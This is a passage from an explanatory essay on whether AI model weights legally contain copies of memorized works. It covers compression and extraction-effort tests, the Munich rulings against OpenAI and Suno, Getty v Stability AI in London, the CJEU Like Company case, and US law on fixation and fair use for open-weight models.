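They also object that extraction can't distinguish a hard drive that stores a file from one whose owner has deleted the file but from which an expert could still reconstruct it. This may not be a flaw, because deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the drive's index. The data stays in place until something overwrites it, so in the ordinary sense the drive still contains the file. If the expert has to fill gaps from prior knowledge, the description-length test attributes that part to the expert. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the similar example of scrolls carbonized in the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE. The text was in the scrolls all along, but it was unreadable until researchers recently used X-ray scans and machine learning to make out the letters.

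### Compressed data or instructions

On a broader view, the weights are a compressed version of the whole training set. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, describe training as the compression algorithm, running the model as decompression, and the prompt as the decoding key. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible. More probable text can be encoded in fewer bits, so training is in effect a search for the weights that compress the text best.

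They illustrate this with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957 to be grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each of the remaining words a probability above 0.9, so the last four words together take fewer than three bits to encode. A model that had learned only what English words mean would be unlikely to predict "sleep" after "ideas", so Llama must have memorized the sentence. Five words would normally be far too few to prove memorization, but they are more convincing when the sentence makes no sense.

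This is good evidence about one famous sentence, but not about the rest of the training data, most of which cannot fit into the weights. Franceschelli and colleagues accept that much of the compression is lossy, and that some texts lose more than others. But once a text has lost nearly everything distinctive, the remainder is like the table of letter frequencies, which is derived from the text but does not contain it. The writer Ted Chiang has called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann correct him by pointing out that the blur is uneven and a few parts are perfectly sharp.

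Others doubt that even the sharp parts are copies. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley said he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or "a set of instructions" for creating one on request. This view has some intuitive appeal, since instructions for making something are different from the thing itself. Nobody can point to the weights that store a particular novel, because each weight contributes to many outputs and there is no index.

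Being unable to locate a work in a file is a weak argument that the work isn't there, because the two random-looking files together contain the song even though it can't be found in either one. Copies and instructions also overlap, since a ZIP file consists largely of instructions such as "go back 300 characters and copy the next 12". If instructions determine every word of a novel, they contain the novel just as a ZIP file does. A recipe is different because it leaves out nearly everything about any particular cake.

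Lemley and Cooper draw a similar distinction. They think Llama 3.1 70B has stored instructions for *Harry Potter* that are close enough to a copy for a court to treat them as one. When a book emerges only after a great many attempts with different results, they say the model has only "a set of ingredients". They compare this with *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as the player reaches them, and argue that a planet nobody has visited is not yet in the game. By the description-length test, that depends on how the game works. The game already contains the planet if the planet's coordinates fully determine what it looks like, but not if the game makes random choices when the player arrives.

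### Ease of extraction

Lemley and Cooper conclude that a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They offer this as the most likely reading of American law, but it can also qualify the second premise. Under this test, the ZIP file contains a work and Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter*, but the toothpick, pi and the encrypted file without a key do not contain the works they encode.

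They don't say how many attempts would be too many, but they doubt that there is a copy when extraction takes hundreds or thousands. They compare a model to an enormous decision tree, with a branch for every possible next token. If a prompt yields the memorized passage once in a thousand attempts, they argue, the other 999 outputs were surely not stored in the model beforehand, because it would then have to store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It therefore seems odd to say that the remaining one was stored.

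They recognize the weakness of this argument. The memorized passage might have a probability of one in 1,000, and each alternative one in 100 million. Another thousand attempts would probably produce the same passage again, along with a new set of alternatives. Description length explains the difference. Specifying an ordinary branch of the tree takes about as many bits as encoding its text using any good model of English, just as an address in pi is as long as the string it leads to. Specifying the memorized branch takes far fewer bits than its text would otherwise require.

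Cooper and Grimmelmann propose a much lower threshold. They imagine a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time. It plainly contains the record, so an object can contain a work without reliably producing it. But the probability of producing the work must be high enough to rule out coincidence, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce *A Tale of Two Cities* by accident. Lemley and Cooper agree that this is the right standard for showing memorization, but deny that meeting it is enough to establish a copy. Cooper co-wrote both papers, and the later one, with Lemley, narrows the claim made in the earlier one.

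For a 50-token passage, the two standards differ widely. Coincidence is ruled out once fewer than about 50 to 90 bits are missing, depending on the book, while "relatively little effort" might mean ten bits or fewer. The song that took 176 attempts, with roughly a 0.6% chance on each, would be among the cases where Lemley and Cooper doubt that there is a copy, even though nearly all of its melody came from the model.

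A threshold can be set even though the outputs are random, because the weights, a prompt and a decoding method together fix the probability of each passage before anything is generated. The threshold has to specify all three. If a passage with a probability of 0.1% is the most likely continuation, random sampling will produce it about once in a thousand attempts, while beam search may produce it every time. People who download the weights can choose the decoding method, so it would make sense to apply the threshold to the best method generally available.

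The answer also depends on whether the threshold applies to passages or to the whole book. Suppose a model gives each of the 2,000 passages in a 100,000-token novel a probability of 0.1%, given the text before it. Specifying the whole novel then takes 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 bits, a tiny fraction of its length, so by the description-length test the weights contain nearly all of it. Someone who owns the book could reproduce it in about two million attempts by checking each output against the book and keeping the correct passages. But a reader without the book could not tell which of a thousand continuations was the real one, and would have a one in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting the whole novel in a single run of random sampling. Unless a better decoding method helps, the file is much like an encrypted file without its key for that reader.

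Finally, the effort needed to extract a work depends on the methods available, and Lemley and Cooper expect later methods to recover more. Under their test, a set of weights might contain no copy of a novel when released but contain one two years later, although nobody has changed the file. Cooper and Grimmelmann would say the novel had been there all along, as they say of the Holly Black biography. The difference matters for an open-weight release because a developer who learns of the copy two years later can no longer withdraw it.

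## German and British rulings on whether a model is a copy

Lemley and Cooper's test of relatively little effort is a prediction about American courts. European judges have already had to decide whether particular models contain particular works. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs in its training data. A week later a regional court in Munich found copies of German song lyrics in OpenAI's language models, and on 31 July 2026 the same court found copies of six songs in the models behind Suno, an American music generator. The claimants in the two cities had argued quite different things, though commentators often treat the London and Munich rulings as opposites.

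### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, brought both Munich cases. In the first, it sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to GEMA's claim, as the law firm summary Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes it, ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple queries. The court reasoned from these outputs back to the weights:

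1. The developer trained the model on the work.
2. Simple prompts lead to outputs in which the work is recognizable.
3. Chance does not explain the match, and neither does the prompt.
4. The work must therefore be fixed in the model's parameters.
5. In EU law, fixing a work in any form is a reproduction.
6. Storing the model is therefore a reproduction of the work, even when nobody is using it.

Step 3 was easy in this case, because a short question supplies almost none of the words in the answer. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also reports that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%". According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the models only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the models could still output them in recognizable form.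 The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that rightsholders who make lyrics available online implicitly agree to such use.

Some critics accept the first four steps but not the fifth. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz says it is uncontroversial that models can memorize training data, but he dislikes the word "storage". He points out that copyright gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce a work, but no exclusive right to memorize it. To him, it matters that the model can reproduce the lyrics and that it did. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a blog post, goes further and argues that the court misunderstood how machine learning works.

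If only outputs count, OpenAI can comply by blocking the lyrics with an output filter and keep the same weights. If the court is right, the infringement continues for as long as the weights are on a server in Germany, even if a filter blocks the lyrics or nobody ever asks for them.

### Six songs from Suno

The court explained its reasoning at much greater length in the second case, which ended with Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026). Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings and did not dispute that the six songs were among them. To give German users a faster service, it kept the models on servers in Germany, and GEMA argued that these stored models were copies of the songs. (The court also held that offering the models communicated the songs to the public and that the American training was not fair use.)

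GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the full lyrics of each song, its title and a musical style, but did not specify a melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times and submitted one recording per song to the court. Suno makes two recordings each time, so the last column shows what the success rate would be if all the other recordings had failed.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Identical prompts | Lowest possible success rate |
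|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 0.3% |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 0.4% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 3.6% |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 4.2% |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 6.3% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | Latino pop | 4 | 12.5% |

The true rates may be much higher. GEMA said that other recordings also infringed and that it had picked the clearest example of each song.

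The court defined a training item as memorized when the model's parameters contain at least part of its content, not just information about it such as patterns and correlations. The copy need not be complete or exact. An exact copy would hardly be possible in a music model, because training cuts the sound into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discards much of the detail. The judges therefore asked whether a listener could recognize the song.

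Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of complex prompts. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, but the court found that only 338 concerned the six songs. It also held that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the same input and parameters produce the same probabilities in every run. Steering would mean changing the context, for example with prompts that comment on earlier results and suggest what to do next.

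The court said the lyrics did not determine the music either. They influence which notes are stressed, but a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song, in any key and with any chords. The description-length test gives the same result.

The court also cited *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the lyrics of songs with nonsense of similar sound, rhyme and rhythm. Suno's model still generated music close to the originals, which makes it even harder to attribute the melody to the prompt. The sound of the words apparently cues a melody that the model has already stored.

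Suno gave the court a similar explanation. It said that training data can contain several versions of a song, which strengthens the association between the song's title, genre or lyrics and its musical properties. If a user then enters the title, genre or lyrics, the output will tend to have similar musical properties, especially if the information entered is rare in the training data. Suno did not claim that the resemblance was due to chance, and the court ruled out chance because the matching passages were too long and complex.

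Suno argued that its model's parameters could not possibly hold exact or nearly exact copies of the training data. The court called this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had stored six songs, not all of the data. GEMA did not have to explain why the model had memorized those six. Capacity measurements of language models support the court's response to the capacity argument.

### Objections to the evidence

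Suno asked the court to appoint an independent expert on whether the songs were in the model. The court refused, saying that whether weights can be a reproduction was a legal question. It said it was not assuming that the model worked like a database or that its outputs were exact copies. Suno had also failed to give any other plausible explanation for the outputs.

*AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, criticizes this refusal because models differ and the judges relied on academic literature and on experts hired by the parties. It also doubts that a prompt containing the whole lyrics is "simple", especially when someone has to enter it up to 176 times. GEMA refused to submit the other recordings, and Freshfields thinks that so many different results from one prompt cast doubt on whether a copy exists.

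The objection about the lyrics doesn't apply to GEMA's claim, which concerned the music, not the words. The missing recordings matter more, because under Lemley and Cooper's test the outcome could depend on whether one in 352 recordings of "Atemlos" resembled the song or half of them did. The judgment doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The court didn't need to know, because it set no minimum probability. In its view, probability can be relevant to the factual question of whether the model has memorized a song, but not to the legal question of whether memorizing it is a reproduction.

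The court's explanation for the varying results is not very convincing. It said that the core of the model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same probabilities, and chance enters only when the software picks from them. That is correct, but it is equally true for songs that were not in the model's training data, so it is not evidence of memorization. The length of the match is good evidence of memorization.

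An expert with access to the parameters might have been able to measure the probabilities directly, as Cooper and colleagues did for books. The court mentioned that researchers use such methods when they don't know what was in the training data, but considered them unnecessary here because it could compare the outputs with songs that Suno admitted using. That comparison was probably enough to show that the melodies came from the model, but not how easily an ordinary user could get them.

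Comparing outputs with originals is also slow. Freshfields notes that the judgment took 137 pages to cover six songs, and expects better output filters to make such evidence harder to collect. Those filters would protect a company like Suno, which does not release its weights, but not the developer of an open-weight model, because a claimant could download the model and test it without the filter.

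### Why any form of fixation was enough

Both judgments rest on Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". In German case law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly (with the help of a device, as with a record or a memory card).

The court compared the model with formats that judges already treat as reproductions. An MP3 file or a thumbnail of a photograph counts as a reproduction even though it lacks some of the original's detail. The parameters that encode a song are spread throughout the model, just as the information about a picture is spread throughout a progressive JPEG file. No single parameter has to be protected by copyright, and neither does a single byte of the JPEG.

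Suno replied that a reproduction must be a distinct object that one can identify precisely and objectively. It relied on a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that the taste of a cheese cannot be a copyright work, because people perceive tastes too differently. The Munich judges answered that this test decides whether something is a work, not whether someone has copied it, and that anyone can identify a song objectively.

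Suno also argued that a stored copy must have a stable address and give the same result every time. The court replied that a reproduction needn't be repeatable, and that the stored state is in any case stable and reproducible for someone with full access to the parameters. The court also didn't require a "parameter player" that could make the individual numbers audible, as long as people could hear the song.

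Users could perceive the works in Suno's model through an ordinary account, but the court said this was not decisive. In its view, a model is a reproduction even if perceiving the work in it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. If access is difficult, the work may not be publicly accessible, but that matters for a different right. The court acknowledged that a standard commentary on German copyright law takes the opposite view.

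This point was a side issue for Suno, whose customers never see the parameters, but it is central for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one has full access to it and can switch off the randomness, so that a prompt gives the same output every time. On the court's reasoning, a copy of the file on a computer in Germany would presumably be a reproduction of every protected work the model has memorized.

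It is unclear how far this goes. The German definition requires that a work be fixed and that it can be made perceptible. The passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized only in a statistical sense may be fixed in the weights, but it is doubtful that anyone can make them perceptible. The court didn't have to settle the limit, because GEMA had recordings of all six songs.

### The text and data mining exception

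A reproduction is lawful in the EU if an exception covers it. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The directive defines such mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. OpenAI and Suno both argued that training a model fits this definition.

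The Munich court partly agreed. It divided the life of a model into collecting and preparing the data, training, and use. Developers have to copy works to prepare them for analysis, and the exception covers these copies. Its rationale is that analysis extracts only information, which copyright doesn't protect, so the author loses very little. But a song that remains in the parameters after training serves no further analysis, so the court concluded that this copy was not made "for the purposes of" text and data mining.

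Suno asked the court to extend the exception to memorized works by analogy. The judges refused, reasoning that authors are in a completely different position once a model can reproduce the work itself. The exception provides for no payment, so extending it would leave authors to bear the whole loss from a risk that only developers create. Suno also pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. In the court's view, these duties help rightsholders enforce their rights but do not replace a licence.

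After the OpenAI ruling, commentators disagreed about whether the exception covers training. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, says the court held that the exception does not apply to the training process itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as allowing training if it doesn't lead to memorization. The Suno judgment supports Open Future's reading, since the court states there that the exception generally applies to training and excludes only the reproductions in the model.

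A developer who relies on the exception therefore can't be sure the finished model is lawful, because no test can rule out memorization. The opt-out also matters much less for memorized works. GEMA had declared one on its website, but the court's reasoning about copies in the model would apply equally to an author who had never opted out.

### Getty Images and Stable Diffusion

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claims about the training and the outputs during the trial. It had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means importing an infringing copy, or possessing or dealing in one in the course of business.

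Under British law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Stability argued that only a physical object can be an article. The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed and accepted that Stable Diffusion was an article even though it is only data. Weights downloaded from abroad can therefore be an infringing copy in principle.

Getty then argued that the model could be an infringing copy without containing any photographs. Stability had copied millions of them to train it, so making the model in the United Kingdom would have involved infringement. On that reading, if a scholar illegally photocopied a hundred novels and wrote a study that quoted none of them, the study might be an infringing copy of all hundred. The judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, so it must contain the work.

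The judge found that Stable Diffusion contained none of Getty's photographs. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* (Fairhurst, 2026) attributes this finding partly to evidence and partly to Getty's concessions. Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs, and it read the law as not requiring it to show this.

GEMA built its case in Munich on outputs it had produced for each of its songs, whereas the parties in London were not arguing over whether particular photographs could be recovered from the weights. Accounts of a clash between the two rulings tend to leave out this difference. Freshfields, for instance, contrasts them by saying, correctly, that the High Court heard technical experts at length before finding that the model did not contain copies.

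The courts still disagree somewhat. The British judge described the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, and OpenAI and Suno argued much the same in Munich without success. But both courts assumed that a model is a copy of a work only if it contains the work. Stable Diffusion has memorized some images, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. The owner of the rights to such an image could make GEMA's argument in London, and the judge's reading of "infringing copy" would not prevent it from succeeding.

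### The appeals and the EU's Court of Justice

None of these rulings is final.

| Case | Decision so far | State of the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | OpenAI's models contain the lyrics | Under appeal |
| GEMA v Suno | Suno's models contain the six songs | Appeal expected in September 2026 |
| Getty v Stability AI | Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy | Heard in the week of 9 November 2026 |

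Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported in August that the OpenAI ruling was under appeal. Freshfields expects the questions from the Suno case to go through the higher German courts and reach the EU's Court of Justice. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce the ban on storing the six songs in Suno's models in Germany if it puts up €150,000 as security. Two more cases, both about children's books, are pending before the Munich court.

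The trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law. Fairhurst is less sure, given how much depended on the facts and on Getty's concessions. If Getty wins, what a model has memorized will no longer matter in Britain. Any model whose training would have infringed British copyright could be an infringing copy as a whole, and businesses could not sell, distribute or possess it there. A developer who published such a model's weights could be liable for works that nobody could extract from them. If Getty loses, the next claimants will have to prove memorization.

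The Court of Justice will make the final ruling for the EU, and its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them. The company relies on press publishers' special right over online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. The court's Grand Chamber of fifteen judges heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*.

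An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges on 3 November to reject the questions about training because they were hypothetical. Nothing indicated that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" anyway. GEMA did not face the first problem, because Suno admitted using the songs.

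Szpunar still discusses the hypothetical questions, including the model itself, in a part headed "The trained model in itself". But he warns that on such matters he will sometimes give only a provisional view. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his view that the text and data mining exception generally permits the use of protected works for training, but does not mention whether a trained model is a copy. His advice agrees with the Munich court on the preparation of training data, though that court's decisions depended on what remains in the model after training.

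Szpunar's main advice concerns the chatbot's answers. Gemini can look up an article on the web and base its answer on that, which may infringe the publisher's right even if the weights contain nothing of the article. Szpunar suggests asking whether Gemini bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, and whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Like Company's example was a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summary included an invented pool and its dimensions, and that Szpunar doubted it infringed.

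The judges don't have to follow him. If they do, they will rule on what a chatbot shows its users, but not on whether the model behind it is a copy. That question will stay open until another court, perhaps one hearing the Munich appeals, refers it to them.

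## Whether a model is a copy under United States law

No American court has decided whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper wrote in November 2026 that US courts had not confronted the question, and none of the other rulings reported this year resolves it. Lawyers have to work from a definition Congress wrote in 1976, older cases about gardens, video games and streaming, and a 2025 Copyright Office report. These sources fairly clearly support treating the *Harry Potter* text in Llama 3.1 70B as a copy, but they are much less clear about works that take a thousand attempts to extract. Even where there is a copy, fair use may excuse it.

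### The statutory definition

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their works in copies. Under Section 101 of the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work in fixed form, whether the technology used to fix it existed in 1976 or came later. People must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A work is fixed when its embodiment is stable enough to allow this "for a period of more than transitory duration".

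The requirement of a material object is easy to meet, because the drive that stores a model's weights is an object even though the weights themselves are only numbers. The London court had to decide whether mere data could be an "article", but in the United States this requirement is met if the data is on somebody's computer. Each person who downloads the model adds another such object.

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, takes the straightforward view of fixation in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025). It treats weights as fixed because they are numbers that do not change unless someone trains the model further. It also reasons that people can perceive memorized works with the aid of a machine, because software can generate and display them. Like the Munich court, the Office compares weights to a JPEG file.

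Lemley and Cooper agree that a work can be fixed in weights, but only if people can reliably perceive or reproduce it from them. They draw "reliably," a word the Act does not use, from their reading of the stability requirement, which they apply to the embodiment of the work and not just to the numbers. A memorized passage may appear on one run and not on the next, even though the numbers stay the same. The Office's reasoning does not require reliability. Under both readings, Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *Harry Potter*, because it can reproduce the book every time. The readings could differ on a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts.

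For an open-weight model, this difference matters less than it seems, because anyone with the weights can use beam search, which often recovers such a passage on the first attempt. The main disagreement is about works that can be extracted only by repeated random sampling.

The definition is also flawed because, read literally, it would make infringement impossible. A copy must contain a fixed work, and a work counts as fixed only if someone embodied it "by or under the authority of the author". Pirates lack that authority, so nothing they make would be a copy. Congress used the same definition for infringement and for deciding which works get copyright. The phrase makes sense only for the second purpose, since a stranger's secret recording of an improvised speech should not count as the speaker's own fixation.

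Courts have always ignored the problem or failed to notice it, and Lemley and Cooper don't expect it to save an AI company from liability. They mention it because it undermines any claim that the plain words of the Act settle the matter. A judge who must disregard some of those words anyway has more reason to consider the law's purpose.

### Gardens, games and buffers

In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court held that an artist's wildflower garden in a public park could not have copyright because it was "simply too changeable" to be fixed. The same definition of fixation applies to infringement, so a developer might argue that a model with unpredictable outputs isn't fixed either. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far even about gardens, which people plan with blueprints and can largely reproduce. The analogy is also poor because the garden itself changed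 with the seasons, while a model's outputs vary but its weights file stays the same, bit for bit, on every computer that stores it.

Video games are a closer analogy. What appears on the screen depends on the player, but in *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982) an appeals court found the display fixed because a substantial portion of the sights and sounds recurred in every game. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the court held that files adding new levels to an existing game infringed, even though they contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions about which artwork to put where. This makes it harder to argue that weights can't infringe because they are only instructions for producing a book. But the instructions in *Micro Star* referred to artwork already stored in the game, while it is disputed whether a language model's weights store the book.

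The buffer cases concern how long a copy must last. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), a court held that software loaded into a computer's memory was fixed because it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose errors. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), another court held that a television programme was not fixed in a buffer that kept each small piece for no more than 1.2 seconds. The second ruling may protect the short-lived data inside a computer while a model generates an answer, but it offers little protection for weights, which can stay on a disk for years.

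Lemley and Cooper would still like judges to take from the buffer cases the broader principle that data shouldn't count as a copy if it merely helps to produce something else and nobody can perceive it. They concede that this would extend the law. The principle would also fit an open-weight model less well than one behind an interface, because people who download the weights can examine them and extract what they contain.

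### Copies that nobody sees

The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive *or* reproduce a work. Someone who copies a weights file without running the model reproduces whatever works are in it. Courts have generally rejected the theory that a copy must communicate something to someone. For example, they have protected unpublished letters and calculated damages for copies of software that nobody used. Lemley and Cooper think Congress would improve the law by deleting "reproduced" from the definition, so that only copies that reach people would count. But they worry that the current Congress would make things worse if it reopened the Act.

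Under existing law, a developer could argue that the copying is *de minimis*, or too trivial to matter. This usually depends on how much was copied. A developer might escape liability if its model has memorized only one short passage of a novel, or can recite only the copyright notice or the author's quotations from other people. Courts also consider how visible the copied work is. One court called the use *de minimis* when a film showed a pinball machine in the background of a scene.

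Lemley and Cooper suggest that even a heavily memorized book could be trivial in this sense if users can't extract it in practice, because it takes a thousand attempts or filters block it. No court has gone that far, and they cite a study of *de minimis* cases in which the argument usually failed. If a court did accept their suggestion, the argument about filters would help OpenAI and Anthropic but not the developer of an open-weight model. Such a developer would have to show that the text is hard to extract from the weights themselves, which it might well be able to do for *Sandman Slim* but could not do for *Harry Potter*.

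A developer could also argue that nobody decided to make the copy. Haviv and colleagues emphasize that the user chooses to generate an output, and Lemley and Cooper think a court might hold that a model's retention of training text was not a volitional act. American courts often require a volitional act for direct liability, but not an intention to infringe. This defence is more plausible for training, where memorization is an unwanted side effect, than for publication. A developer uploads the weights on purpose, even if it doesn't know which books are in them.

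### What judges have said about models

The first plaintiffs argued that training on their work was enough to make a model an infringing derivative work, meaning one based on an earlier work, such as a translation. Judge Vince Chhabria called this theory "nonsensical" in the first *Kadrey v. Meta* ruling, in November 2023. A blog post, *the rare bug is an existential threat* (2025), quotes his remark that the theory would require Llama to be similar to Sarah Silverman's book, an idea that "makes my head explode". The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had not alleged that Llama could output their books or anything close to them.

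The artists who sued over Stable Diffusion did allege something like that. After Judge William Orrick dismissed their claim about the model in 2023, they filed a more detailed complaint that included the boast by Stability AI's former head about how far the company had compressed its training images. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), Orrick let the new claim go ahead. The works might be in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", but he did not consider that an obstacle at that stage. He also refused to dismiss the claim against a company that had taken no part in training the model and had only downloaded and used it.

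That makes *Andersen* the most relevant American ruling for people who download open weights, but it decides very little. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are plausible and asks whether they would amount to infringement if true. Orrick did not find that Stable Diffusion contains any of the artists' pictures. He would consider the evidence at the summary judgment hearing, which will not take place until 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

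The Copyright Office thinks both judges were right, because the complaints were different. It says weights can infringe only if the model has retained substantial protectable expression from the work. If it has, the Office sees "a strong argument" that copying the weights reproduces the work, even when the person copying them had no part in the training. Courts don't have to follow the Office, and Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case in support of treating weights as copies. Its factual reasoning is hard to fault, though, because a prompt containing only Ann Graham Lotz's name can't have supplied the portrait of her.

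### Kadrey, Bartz and the missing case

Chhabria ruled again in June 2025, this time on evidence. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he held that Meta's training on thirteen authors' books was fair use because the use was highly transformative and the authors had no evidence of market harm. Llama is an open-weight model, but the ruling offers little guidance on releasing weights that contain memorized text, because the record showed hardly any copy of the books in Llama's weights. Even prompts designed to extract training text had produced no more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book.

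Later measurements suggest that the record was accurate for some of the plaintiffs but is weak evidence about Llama in general. Researchers could extract almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B. By the statistical standard, the model has memorized nearly a third of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. It can also reproduce *Harry Potter*. J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff, but if she sued Meta, she could present evidence that Chhabria never saw.

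In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also from June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed, without deciding, that Anthropic's models kept compressed copies of the authors' books. He still found that the training was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative" and noting that it had not led to infringing substitutes, according to JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library*. The authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Anthropic kept the weights private and ran software between the model and its users to block such text.

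| | *Kadrey* (2025) | *Bartz* (2025) | A suit over *Harry Potter* in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public download the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the work memorized? | The evidence showed very little | The judge assumed so | Yes, almost completely |
| Can the developer block infringing text? | Not once people have the weights | Yes | Not once people have the weights |
| Result | Training was fair use | Training was fair use | No ruling yet |

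A developer that releases weights containing whole books therefore can't rely on either ruling alone. Relying on both doesn't help much, because each judge could disregard the danger that the other case lacked.

### Fair use and the published weights

Fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. The defendant has to prove that the use was fair.

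Lemley and Cooper think that many of the arguments that training is fair use also apply to a copy in the weights. If a novel stays latent in the model and merely influences how it words new, non-infringing text, keeping it there is about as transformative as training on it, and the effect on sales is similar. But the model is usually a commercial product, or the basis of one, while the training data is not. The Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

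Their argument depends on the novel staying latent. A company that controls access to its model can try to keep it latent, but a developer that has published the weights can only hope that people won't look for it. So a finding that training was fair doesn't automatically extend to releasing the weights. Under *Warhol*, the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so courts have to look at each use separately. Alsup did this in *Bartz*, where he treated the training as fair but not Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books.

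In the Google Books case, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that scanning whole books for a search engine was fair use. The court considered both the snippets that searchers could see and the risk that hackers might get hold of the complete scans, and it was satisfied that Google had secured the scans. A developer that publishes weights does not try to secure the memorized books. However, Google's scans were readable copies of every book, while few books can be extracted in full from a set of weights.

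The amount taken may also count against publication. Developers argue that they need complete books for training, and Alsup accepted this. But a model doesn't need to be able to recite *Harry Potter* to write a business letter or summarize an article, so keeping the whole text in the released version is harder to justify. The developer's best answer is that it can't avoid this. Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can eliminate all memorization, and say that trying to remove a work from a finished model can damage the model in other ways. That answer is good for obscure passages that nobody knew were there, but weaker for a famous book, which the developer could test for before release.

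The developer of an open-weight model has its best case on market harm, because hardly anyone would download a model with 70 billion parameters to read *Harry Potter*. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by the model's outputs "under realistic conditions". Those conditions include OpenAI's filters in the case of ChatGPT. For downloaded weights, they would include people running the model without any filter, but the great majority of those people have no interest in extracting novels. If courts accept this approach, an author would need evidence that people use the weights to obtain the book, not just that researchers can.

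In the same litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, denies that training is transformative. It also argues that a robust market for training licences exists, so unlicensed use causes harm whatever the model outputs. If these arguments are right, a court could find the developer of an open-weight model liable for the training without deciding whether the weights are a copy.

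### Cases still pending

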